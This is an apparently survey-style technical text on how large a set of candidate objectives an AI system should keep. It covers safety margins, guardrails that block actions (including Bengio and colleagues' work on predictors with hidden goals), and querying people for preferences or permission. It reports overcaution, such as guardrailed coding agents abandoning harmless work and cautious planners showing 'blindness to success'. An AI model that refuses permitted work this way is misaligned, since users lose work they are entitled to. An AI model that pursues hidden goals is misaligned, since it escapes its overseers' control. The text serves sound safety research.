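A designer could use the detection calculation for objectives if each objective gave probabilities for what people would do. The noisy model of human choice provides these by assuming that people pick an action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$. For the courier who always crosses the river by the bridge, the "speed" objective at $\alpha=1$ implies that she wades through the ford on about 0.7% of trips, and "dry" implies that she practically never does. An observer who had to choose between the two objectives after 240 trips would be wrong about 10% of the time. If the threshold is 10% and "dry" is the reference, "speed" leaves the set after about 240 trips, and the robot takes the bridge in the new town instead of staying at the depot.

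The number of trips needed depends heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$, which describes a less error-prone courier, the observer would need more than 35,000 trips. If the courier never makes mistakes, no number of trips is enough. The designer therefore has to know how noisy people's choices are, or estimate it from situations where their objective is clear.

The evidence must also cover the situations in which the candidates disagree. In the growth example, a model that predicts a much lower payoff also predicts different data, so the data limit how bad the worst case can be. If a robot has never encountered lava, its data can't distinguish one lava penalty from another, and the detection error probability for any two penalties stays at 50%. The designer therefore has to limit the penalty using a prior, a common scale for the candidates or new evidence about lava.

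If the model of human choice is wrong, more data can push the right objective out of the set. Suppose raters enjoy flattery, but the designer assumes they judge only quality. Each new comparison then adds to the apparent evidence against the right objective, which drops out of the set as the designer becomes more confident.

For a plural set, the test would select the wrong members. If the designer uses the majority's utility as the reference, the test would remove a minority whose wishes are clearly different, because its utility is easy to tell apart from the reference, and would keep groups that want nearly the same as the majority. Detectability can help size only the set of utilities that each person may plausibly have.

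## What a safety margin costs and how large it should be

A 95% credible region and a 10% detection error probability are conventions that don't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. To account for that harm, a designer has to weigh the risk of leaving out the right objective, in which case the guarantee no longer applies, against the risk of including too many candidates. An overly large set makes the system forgo good actions, and a single mistaken candidate can block every action.

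Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, estimate both errors from past cases in which the truth later came out. Their first measure is miscoverage, the probability that the truth lies outside the set. The second is regret, here measured against the best decision in hindsight. For a set of a given size, a slightly simplified version of their estimate is

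$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell+\frac{B}{n+1}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over $n$ past cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the next case being as bad as possible. If the truth fell outside the set in 4 of 99 cases, for example, the estimated miscoverage is 5%. Repeating this for sets of different sizes shows how much regret each reduction in miscoverage costs. The designer picks a size and then checks it on fresh cases, because the choice itself biases the original estimates.

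The method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. A delivery service can build a record of old cases by finding out afterwards what each customer wanted, but a robot that has never encountered lava has no record of how it should treat lava.

A set can also miss the true objective without causing harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a system stays safe as long as the worst case in its set is at least as pessimistic as the truth. Gupta's small ellipsoid works for a similar reason, although it almost certainly excludes the right objective. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed, objects that their guarantee has no approximately correct fallback if the truth is missing from the set. That objection still applies in part, because nobody can check whether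 the worst case is pessimistic enough to cover a danger that hasn't been described.

A large set also doesn't always reduce performance much. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) bounds the reduction using both the size of the forecast errors and how sensitive the decision is to them. If one action is best under every candidate, the optimizer loses nothing when the candidates disagree about everything else. The set's shape matters too, as Behzadian and colleagues found. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives examples of sets with the same 85% coverage but different worst-case losses.

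### A threshold for acting

Suppose a system considers many possible actions. Its estimates of their gains follow a standard normal distribution, and each true gain is normal around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The system acts only if the estimate exceeds $k$. (With a credible region, $k$ grows with the number of uncertain features, but here the designer can choose it freely.)

The expected gain per action considered is

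$$\int_k^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx=\varphi(k)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The most the system could expect is $\varphi(0)$, by accepting every action with a positive estimate, so a margin of $k$ keeps a share $e^{-k^2/2}$ of the attainable gain.

| $k$ | Chance of harm, least certain accepted action | Chance of harm, average accepted action | Share of expected gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
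| 0 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 7.9% | 61% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1.1% |

The best margin depends on how bad harm is. Suppose that any action with a negative true gain also brings a fixed extra cost $C$, in the same units as the gains. An action with an estimate of exactly $k$ is then worth $k-C\,\Phi(-k)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best margin makes this zero:

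| Extra cost of harm, $C$ | Best $k$ | Share of expected gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.1% |

Multiplying the loss from harm by ten raises the best margin by less than one, but that increase removes most of the remaining gain. A designer can also start with a margin and calculate how large the loss must be to justify it. A margin of 3 is right only if the loss from harm is about 2,200 times the standard deviation of an action's gain.

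These figures assume a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the least certain accepted action is less likely to do harm at $k=1$ (9% instead of 16%) but more likely at $k=3$ (0.69% instead of 0.13%). Getting back to 0.13% requires a margin of 5.3, which keeps less than a millionth of the gain. If the severity of harm grows with the cube of the loss, the average severity is infinite under this distribution and no margin is large enough, so the designer has to limit how much any action can destroy.

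The margin should also be larger when harm is permanent, because a single harmful action can end all further gains. If the first harmful action does this but no other damage, the best fixed margin is about 1.1 for a system that will consider 100 actions, 2.2 for 10,000, and 3.0 for a million. The margin rises with the number of actions because a system with a longer future has more gains to lose.

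### How many things can go wrong at once

In 2004 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the loss from caution the "price of robustness" and offered a way to reduce it. Their plans depend on $n$ uncertain numbers, each within a known range. The most cautious planner assumes that all of them take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the designer set a budget $\Gamma$ for how many may do so. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that the plan breaks its limit is at most about

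$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

To keep this below 1%, the plan has to withstand 24 out of 100 values being at their worst, or 105 out of 2,000. The required share falls as $n$ grows because independent errors tend to cancel.

In one of their examples, a planner fills a knapsack with the most valuable selection from 200 items, whose weights may be off by 10%. With no protection, the contents are worth 5,592. A budget of about 37 lowers the value by 1.5%, to 5,506, and limits the chance of an overweight knapsack to 0.57%. Full protection lowers the value by 5.5%.

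A designer could build a candidate set the same way, by assuming that at most $\Gamma$ of the reward weights are badly wrong. The saving depends on the errors being independent. If one biased rater supplied all the weights, they may all be wrong in the same direction. The budget $\Gamma$ also has to be based on how many uncertain numbers the plan uses. For 200 uncertain numbers, a 1% risk requires a budget of 34, but if the plan uses only 20 of them, that budget gives full protection. Calculating the budget from those 20 gives about 11.

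### Guardrails that reject actions

A budget of this kind suits a planner that knows the range of every number. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail instead blocks an action if any theory in a set of sufficiently plausible theories predicts too much harm. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. They prove that the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability.

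The simulated agent started with 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The intermediate values of $\alpha$ that balanced explosions against reward are far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

In practice, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires, even at larger values of $\alpha$, but the overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger.

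The risk allowed at each step also matters. When the limit was 10% per step, the agent exploded often even with a guardrail that used the true theory, since 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. At this limit, the least cautious settings also began to lose reward because early explosions cut the episodes short, so more caution improved both safety and reward up to a point.

Later versions of the proposal rely more on averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends estimating the expected probability of harm across all plausible readings of a safety specification. This can still block an action that is dangerous under only some readings, if those readings are plausible enough. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining,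 would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold.

Because the guardrail compares answering with abstaining, harm that would happen anyway doesn't count against the answer. But log-odds measure proportional changes. Raising the risk from one in a million to three in a million adds 1.1 to the log-odds, while raising it from 25% to 40% adds only 0.7. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second. A designer who cares about total harm would want the reverse, unless the rare harm is far worse. The paper's safety argument is theoretical and concerns predictors that develop hidden goals. It doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by missing data, the kind of error a larger candidate set is meant to prevent.

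*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious even though it maximizes ordinary expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, so once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1. This is certain to happen if it assigns permanent disaster a probability of at least $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% when $L=999$.

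If the shortest program that can recognize some catastrophe is $K$ bits long, an $L$ of at least a constant times $2^K$ guarantees that the agent will never cause the catastrophe before a mentor does. Each additional bit therefore doubles the required $L$, which also doubles Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on how many times the agent defers for safety. That limit is finite however long the agent runs. Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which Cohen and Hutter could not do for their earlier agent. Like that agent, this one avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some $L$ gives an acceptable balance on real tasks.

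*AgentGuard* (2026) measures the effects of a simpler kind of guardrail, a set of 15 learned rules added to a coding agent. Reviewers found 129 cases in which the rules prevented an abnormal action and 32 in which they only made things worse, including seven where they introduced a new abnormal action. In 100 of the 129 successes, the agent still completed all its harmless work. Across all the runs, 55 lost some harmless work, often because the agent gave up on tasks it could have continued safely. Some of the lost work therefore results from how the agent responds to a refusal, which a designer can improve without moving the threshold.

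### Features and options that nobody considered

No safety margin protects a feature that every candidate objective leaves out. Suppose the transport agency's candidates cover speed, noise and fares but not the drivers' rest. Shortening every break makes the buses faster, so the worst-case score goes up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a single proxy that covers only some of the attributes people care about when resources are limited. It gives the exact conditions under which optimizing that proxy indefinitely makes people's utility arbitrarily low. A set of candidates that all omit the same attribute can fail in the same way, because spending resources on that attribute doesn't improve any candidate's score.

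*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction for systems that learn from a fixed data set. If the data cover the good actions poorly, pessimism makes the system too cautious to choose them, and it needs more data. If the class of models is wrong, the system can be confident in wrong estimates, and pessimism doesn't help because the measured uncertainty doesn't reflect the error. The system then needs a better class of models, and widening its margins would only reduce its performance.

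Designers can protect some omitted features indirectly. Staying close to the current timetable preserves the drivers' breaks even if no candidate objective includes them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people get better results if they can update the proxy over time.

The right objective can also be in the set at first and drop out because the system misreads the evidence. In an example from Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging. (Their "choice set" contains the options open to the person, not the candidate objectives.)

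One such mistake can remove an objective from the candidate set. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to "flashy" and "cheap", each of which scores a different packet 1 and the other 0, and assumes that people choose with probability proportional to $e^{3u}$, where $u$ is the packet's score. A single purchase of the packet that "flashy" scores 1 raises the probability of "flashy" to 95.3%, so a 95% credible region no longer contains "cheap". But she saw only one packet, so her purchase gave no evidence about which objective is right.

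Freedman and colleagues tested how much a robot loses by being wrong about a person's options, using four small grid maps with lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot inferred her reward from it using a mistaken list of her options. Its loss was measured against a robot that had the correct list. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but the average was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all her options plus a better one that she didn't have. When the list also left out some of her real options, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. In the worst cases, her demonstration was the poorest one on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of her real preferences.

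With only 24 trials for each type of error, a few extreme cases dominate that average. The mechanism is clear, though, and Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming too many options. Assuming too many tended to leave the robot less certain than it should have been, which gives a worst-case optimizer a larger credible region and makes it more cautious.

### Erring on the large side

Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that caution is generally worth its drawbacks, because researchers who reject a workable way of aligning an AI lose comparatively little, while those who trust an unworkable one may lose an astronomical amount. This argument concerns which assumptions researchers should make, but the same asymmetry favours large candidate sets.

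In the threshold model with $C=100$, the best margin is about 2, with a net value of 0.028 per action considered. A margin of 3 still yields 0.004, but a margin of 1 yields −1.02. Setting the margin one unit too low therefore reduces net value by more than 40 times as much as setting it one unit too high.

That comparison assumes that refusing is harmless. The forum post *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* describes an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving it alone is right if the button starts a launch and disastrous if it cancels one. The post argues that there is no principled way to set a general level of conservatism, because a level that is safe in one possible world may be disastrous in another. A designer who can assign rough probabilities and losses to those worlds can still calculate a compromise, as in the threshold model,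 but without those estimates there is no reason to assume that the largest set is the safest.

People may also replace a useless system with a less careful one, or its own programmers may reduce its caution, as a reader of Bengio's essay warned. Suppose $C=1{,}000$ and the designer must choose between margins of 2 and 3. The stricter system gains 0.004 per action considered, while the looser one loses 0.20. But if users of the stricter system switch to a rival with a margin of 1, they lose 12.3 per action considered. If they would never abandon the looser system, the stricter one is the worse choice when the chance that they switch exceeds about 1.7%.

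This reply is strong where users can easily switch suppliers, but weak where a regulator holds every supplier to the same margin. A developer can also abuse it to defend almost any reduction in caution, because nobody can measure the chance of replacement precisely.

Using different margins for different actions avoids much of the conflict. If harm from routine actions means a loss of 10, a margin of 1.2 keeps half of their expected gain. A margin of 2.8, which suits a loss of 1,000, would leave only about 7% of the net value they could provide. A system that reserves the stricter margin for severe or irreversible harm can therefore remain useful enough to keep. But it has to identify which actions could do such harm, and for a robot facing unfamiliar terrain, the candidate objectives may differ on exactly that.

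## Asking humans questions that shrink the set

In the earlier example of two objectives and a compromise, a worst-case optimizer guarantees 3 by picking the compromise. If it first sees a signal that is right three times in four, it can guarantee 3.75, so the signal is worth 0.75. A fully reliable answer from a human would raise the guarantee to 5 and be worth 2, while a signal that is right less than 60% of the time would be worth nothing. Asking questions can therefore make a system less conservative without its designer having to guess which candidates to drop.

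### What a question is worth

When answers are reliable, each one removes the candidates that contradict it. Let $U_s$ be the set that remains after the answer $s$, and let $V(U)$, as before, be the best guarantee with the set $U$. A maximin optimizer can value a question by how much its guarantee rises after the least helpful answer:

$$\min_s V(U_s)-V(U)$$

This is never negative, because removing candidates can't lower the guarantee.

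The delivery robot that moved to a new town stays at the depot, with a guarantee of 0, because the bridge scores −15 under "speed" and the ford scores −30 under "dry". If it first asks the customer whether she minds a wet parcel, it can take the ford for a score of 15 when she doesn't mind, or the bridge for a score of 20 when she does. Asking therefore raises its guarantee from 0 to 15.

A question can also remove almost the whole set without helping, because an answer helps only if it separates candidates that call for different actions. Suppose the penalty for a wet parcel under "dry" could be any whole number from 50 to 5,000. Learning the exact figure would eliminate thousands of candidates, but "speed" and one version of "dry" would remain, so the robot would still stay at the depot.

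Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose questions by this standard. Their system asks which of two options a person prefers, and it picks the question $q$ that solves

$$\max_q\ \min_s\ \max_\pi\ \min_{u\in U_{q,s}} u(\pi)$$

where $U_{q,s}$ is the set that remains after the answer $s$ to $q$. They designed the method for decisions such as how a Los Angeles agency should allocate scarce housing to homeless people. An official can usually compare two allocation policies but can't write down a full set of weights for fairness and efficiency.

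*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 193 paid online workers, who compared policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each worker answered some questions the method chose and some random ones, then picked one of the two resulting policies. The method did 21% better than random questions at recommending policies the workers valued more.

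### Useful questions that maximin ignores

The answers may reveal that the least favourable candidate is right, however many questions a system asks. Before asking, the system therefore can't guarantee more than the best score attainable under that candidate. In the bus timetable example, no action scores more than −5 under the noise objective, and the compromise timetable already guarantees −5. A maximin optimizer therefore assigns no value to even a complete description of the right objective, although the description might show that the bold timetable would score 10 instead of 4.

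Scoring the status quo at zero makes this problem common, because it arises whenever some candidate favours inaction. With "clear", "keep" and "order" in the set, the tidying robot leaves the papers alone. It could ask whether the owner has laid them out in an order. If she says no, the guarantee rises from 0 to 4, but if she says yes, it stays at 0. In the worst case, asking gains nothing, so a robot that counts interrupting her as even slightly bad will never ask.

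The question does have value under minimax regret. If the robot must pick a single action, its largest regret is 8 before the question. Afterwards it is 4 if she says no and 0 if she says yes, so the question lowers the largest regret by at least 4. Another solution is to average over the possible answers and take the worst case only over the objectives that remain after each one. If the robot gives "order" a probability of 10%, the question raises its expected guarantee by 3.6. This requires probabilities for the answers, which a designer may not have. Vayanos and colleagues also have a version that minimizes regret, and show that the best questions differ between the two rules.

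### Asking about the rewards that matter

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses minimax regret to choose questions for a planner that knows how the world works but has only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. Each question, called a bound query, asks whether the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is at least $b$, where $b$ is the midpoint of that reward's current range, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but the question can be asked as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

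They compared two ways of picking the reward to ask about. The first, "halve largest gap", takes the one with the widest range $\Delta(s,a)$. The second, "current solution", takes the one with the largest value of

$$\max\{f(s,a),\,g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a)$$

Here $f$ is how often the current minimax-regret policy takes that action in that state, and $g$ is how often a rival policy does. The rival is the best policy under the reward function that gives the current policy its highest regret. A wide reward range in a state that neither policy visits scores zero, because narrowing it would not reduce the regret.

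The first test used 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the "current solution" method, the largest possible regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proves that the policy is optimal. At that point the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. The "halve largest gap" method reduced the length to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. The "current solution" method asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few.

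Regan and Boutilier also ran both methods with a maximin planner. Except at the start, the combination of minimax regret and "current solution" questions did better even on the worst-case score, which is what the maximin planner maximizes. One likely reason is that the maximin version weights the ranges only by its own cautious policy's visits, so few of its questions are about the alternatives that might be better.

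The difference was larger in a more realistic task, in which a planner divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. There were 900 combinations of state and action, and finding out what a server gained from an allocation required heavy simulation. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered 12% of the combinations on average, whereas the maximin-driven questions covered 68%. Part of the saving came from known structure, such as the fact that more resources never make a server worse off.

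Regan and Boutilier's simulated user always answered correctly, and they left noisy answers for later work. Minimax regret also takes longer to compute than maximin, though an approximation took under three seconds per question in the server task.

### Asking for permission

A household robot may not need to know how much its owner values everything in the house if it can find out what it is allowed to change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the environment into those the robot may change (free), those it must not change (locked), and those whose status it doesn't know (unknown). The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. This amounts to including, for each unknown feature, a candidate objective that penalizes changing that feature so heavily that no gain could justify it.

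In one example, a robot has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. On other routes it has to open a door, and on some of those it also has to move one of two boxes. The house contains a third box and another door, but they are never worth asking about.

To find this out, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about. The best plan changes the carpet, so the carpet goes on a list of relevant features. The robot then plans again with changes to the carpet forbidden, which adds a door and a box to the list. It keeps forbidding changes to different combinations of the listed features until no plan adds a new one. A feature that never makes the list is irrelevant, because no combination of permissions would lead the robot to change it. A pruning rule skips combinations whose best plan the robot already has, which in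 the example is 11 of 16.

The robot may ask one question about at most $k$ features. Under maximin, it has no reason to prefer any question, because the user may refuse permission for everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare questions by their regret. A question's regret is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of the best alternative, over all the permissions the user might give.

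Suppose a safe route takes 10 minutes. A second route takes 4 minutes and crosses carpets 1 and 2, and a third takes 6 minutes and crosses carpet 3. The robot may ask about two carpets. If it asks about 1 and 2, the worst case is that one of them is locked while carpet 3 is free, and its trip takes 4 minutes longer than if it had asked about carpet 3. If it asks about 1 and 3, the worst case is that 1 and 2 are free and 3 is locked, and its trip takes 6 minutes longer than if it had asked about 1 and 2. The robot should therefore ask about 1 and 2, since the worst-case loss is smaller.

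They tested the method in 1,500 small grid worlds, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found the best question, as exhaustive search did, but with much less computation for larger $k$. A greedy method, which builds up the question a few features at a time, did nearly as well for small $k$ but worse as $k$ increased. The method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about almost all of them, even random questions worked well. Approximations in this search can make a question less useful, but they can't make the robot unsafe, because it still leaves unknown features alone.

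Sometimes no route is safe without permission. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) choose questions to find a safe policy or prove that none exists, using as few as possible on average. The robot now needs a probability that each feature is free. In one example, both available plans change feature 1, and each also changes one other feature, 2 or 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.6. Asking first about feature 2 or 3, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about feature 1 takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

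The method picks questions that make progress towards either finding a safe policy or proving that none exists. In tests with 10 to 14 carpets, its average number of questions was close to the smallest possible. Computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question at 14 carpets. If the robot proves that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the user.

Both methods assume that permission for one feature is no evidence about permission for another, and that the user and the robot understand the features the same way. A user who permits an open door may not have thought of the cat, and the robot won't ask about the cat unless its description of the house includes it.

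### Comparing reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot learned from a single written reward, which gives little information about how the engineer would rank any behaviour except the best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) breaks reward design into a series of small questions in which the designer chooses among a few reward functions.

In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant to buy her cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a non-stop daytime one for $7, but doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. With the new method, she chooses between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither is her favourite, but choosing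 the daytime flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of ten rewards can give only ten different answers, but a series of comparisons can reveal any of more than 3.6 million orderings. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small, random questions led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Choosing questions by how much information they were expected to provide worked much better than choosing them at random.

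These questions still concern one training environment, so the answers reveal nothing about lava if that environment contains none. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collects the environments the system encounters in use, groups them into batches and asks the same question about every environment in a batch. Until it has learned the reward, the system plans cautiously, either by optimizing for the worst case among sampled rewards or by penalizing variance.

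In Liampas's tests, the original method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions, but it never identified the right reward exactly. The batch version identified it after 30, 15 or 10 answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. The 10 answers were all to one question, which the simulated human had to answer separately in ten environments. When each new batch introduced features the system hadn't seen, the batch version needed about 40 answers. For both methods, Liampas chose questions in one of the ways that take less computation, so a better way might change the comparison.

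The cautious planner collected much less reward than the best policy while the system was uncertain, and often stayed near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The loss disappeared at about the time the system became almost sure of the reward. Of the versions he tried, a mild penalty for variance gave a better balance than the worst case over 10 or 100 samples.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

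A language model's reward model needs far more comparisons than a designer would answer for a robot, so developers want to choose them well. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), people in the original version of RLHF compared the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead proposes asking about pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since these are the most ambiguous, and gives a guarantee on how many labels the method needs.

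Near-ties are hard to judge, though. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a person picks the better of two answers 95% of the time if their rewards differ by three points, but only 52% of the time if they differ by a tenth of a point. A system also loses little by choosing the worse of two almost equal answers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) comes closer to measuring a question's value. It picks the comparisons that best identify the aspects of the reward that affect the final model's performance.

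It isn't clear how much it helps to choose questions carefully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers a common system for comparing selection methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method based on the model's uncertainty against random choice with the same number of labels, and the method had trouble beating random choice. This may be because a strong language model already produces varied and relevant answers, so even a random pair is informative. Random questions did well for a similar reason when Zhang and colleagues' robot could ask about nearly everything. Selection matters more when a system can ask only a few questions or when most questions are irrelevant.

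### Whom to ask

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that how informative an answer is depends on who gives it, and describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should help most. When the set contains several people's utilities, the choice of whom to ask determines whose utility the system estimates accurately.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* studies this choice when a language model predicts most people's preferences from their profiles and a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons. It measures how accurately the training data represent each person, and values each label by how much it should improve that accuracy, how poorly the data represent the person so far, and how much priority the developer gives them. The algorithm then repeatedly buys the most valuable label. When the preference for the worst-represented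 people is strong enough, the best allocation maximizes the lowest accuracy, which is maximin applied to data quality.

In the main tests, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on predicted labels alone and training on the true labels. The best rival method closed 50% to 59%, but the absolute gains over it were only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The "people" were mostly synthetic characters.

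When the developer doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, without also favoring those worst represented, that group received more than a third of the labels. Its accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-represented tenth both fell. Adding a strong preference for poorly represented people reversed much of that decline. In the trained models, however, choosing among four such settings changed each measure by at most 0.13 points.

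### Wrong answers

A bound query permanently removes half of a range, so one wrong answer removes the right reward. If each answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, the right reward has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 answers. After a wrong answer, the system gets no sign of the error, and its guarantee keeps rising as the set shrinks even though it no longer covers the right reward.

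Some questions are easier to answer correctly than others. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) chooses pairs of paths for which confusing one with the other would be a serious mistake. These pairs usually differ a lot. In a driving task, the simulated user answered these questions correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for questions chosen to reduce uncertainty. At those rates, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 54% for the first kind of question and 17% for the second. Better questions help, but deleting candidates after every answer is still unsafe.

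Vayanos and colleagues instead allow for errors in each answer. If a person says that she prefers option A to option B, a candidate may still score A lower than B by $\epsilon$, as long as these amounts total no more than a budget $\Gamma$ over all the questions. If random variation in how she values each option has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their formula for 95% confidence gives a budget of about $2.3\sigma$ for one question and $7.4\sigma$ for ten. Allowing for errors makes the set larger, and in the tests in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023), the guaranteed value fell as the error budget grew.

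Soft constraints suit a person who hesitates between two similar options. They give little protection when someone misreads a question and reverses a strong preference, because that error may exceed the budget.

A system can also treat the answer as evidence and model how often it is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's customer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Following her answer then has an expected score of 12 under "speed" and 15 under "dry", so the guarantee falls from 15 to 12. But if the penalty for a wet parcel is 5,000, the expected score under "dry" is −480, and the robot should stay at the depot whatever she says.

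It could ask her three times and stay at the depot unless all three answers agree. If her errors are independent, this guarantees an expected score of 9.6 even with the penalty of 5,000, but it requires two extra questions and leaves a 27% chance that the parcel doesn't move. If she misunderstands the question in the same way each time, asking again doesn't help.

The way a question describes the options can produce errors of this kind. Suppose an outcome is worth 0.75 to someone on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system asks whether she would rather have it for certain or take a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. If she treats a 90% chance as though it were 70%, she will choose the certain outcome. The system will then conclude that this outcome is worth at least 0.9 to her and remove the true value, 0.75, from the set.

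In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) use candidates that each combine a function valuing gains and losses from a reference point with functions describing how the person distorts probabilities. The questions have to narrow down all these functions at once, so the system has more to learn. It also needs assumptions about the functions' shapes. The tests used synthetic questions.

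### Limited attention and late answers

Vayanos and colleagues say that surveys of this kind usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, which isn't many if the options differ in 20 ways. A system therefore needs a rule for when to stop. *RIGA* (2023), which combines questions with a search for good solutions, stops when the minimax regret falls below a threshold $\delta$. The chosen solution is then at most $\delta$ worse than the best one, if the answers were right.

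A higher threshold saves questions but accepts a larger possible loss. The actual loss may be smaller than the threshold. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the system had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the remaining questions only to prove it. A designer who stops halfway may lose almost no performance but won't have that proof.

Answers also take time. If "speed" is the right objective, the delivery robot loses a point for every minute it waits for the customer's reply. After 15 minutes, crossing the ford scores no more than staying at the depot would have, so the question no longer raises the guarantee. A robot that has just come across lava may have even less time. The designer can ask about such situations in advance, but only if someone has thought of them. Liampas's batches supply new questions as the system meets new features, but the system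 has to rely on caution alone the first time it meets each one.

When no useful answer will arrive in time, the system can stop and report the problem, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does, or hand control to a person, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with its mentor. Deferring in either way keeps uncertain candidates in the set, but the task stays undone until a person does it or permits the system to. If the system defers often, it uses up the human attention that choosing questions carefully was meant to save.

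### A false model of the person

More answers don't help if every candidate has the wrong form. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the right reward depended on combinations of features, but the system assumed a simple weighted sum. The questions left the system with little uncertainty, yet it still chose poorly in new environments. A stopping rule based on uncertainty would have ended the questions then, and a worst-case planner would have had few candidates left to make it cautious.

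When the candidate set also included the more complicated rewards, the same simple questions were enough for the system to learn them. But a larger set leaves more candidates to rule out, and someone has to think of the right kind of complication before the set can include it.

Contradictory answers can be a sign that the model does not fit the person. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no objective fits all three answers, and a system that takes them literally ends up with an empty set. Soft constraints can prevent this by treating the contradiction as noise. With a small error budget, a serious mismatch can still empty the set and alert the designer, but with a large budget the mismatch may go unnoticed.
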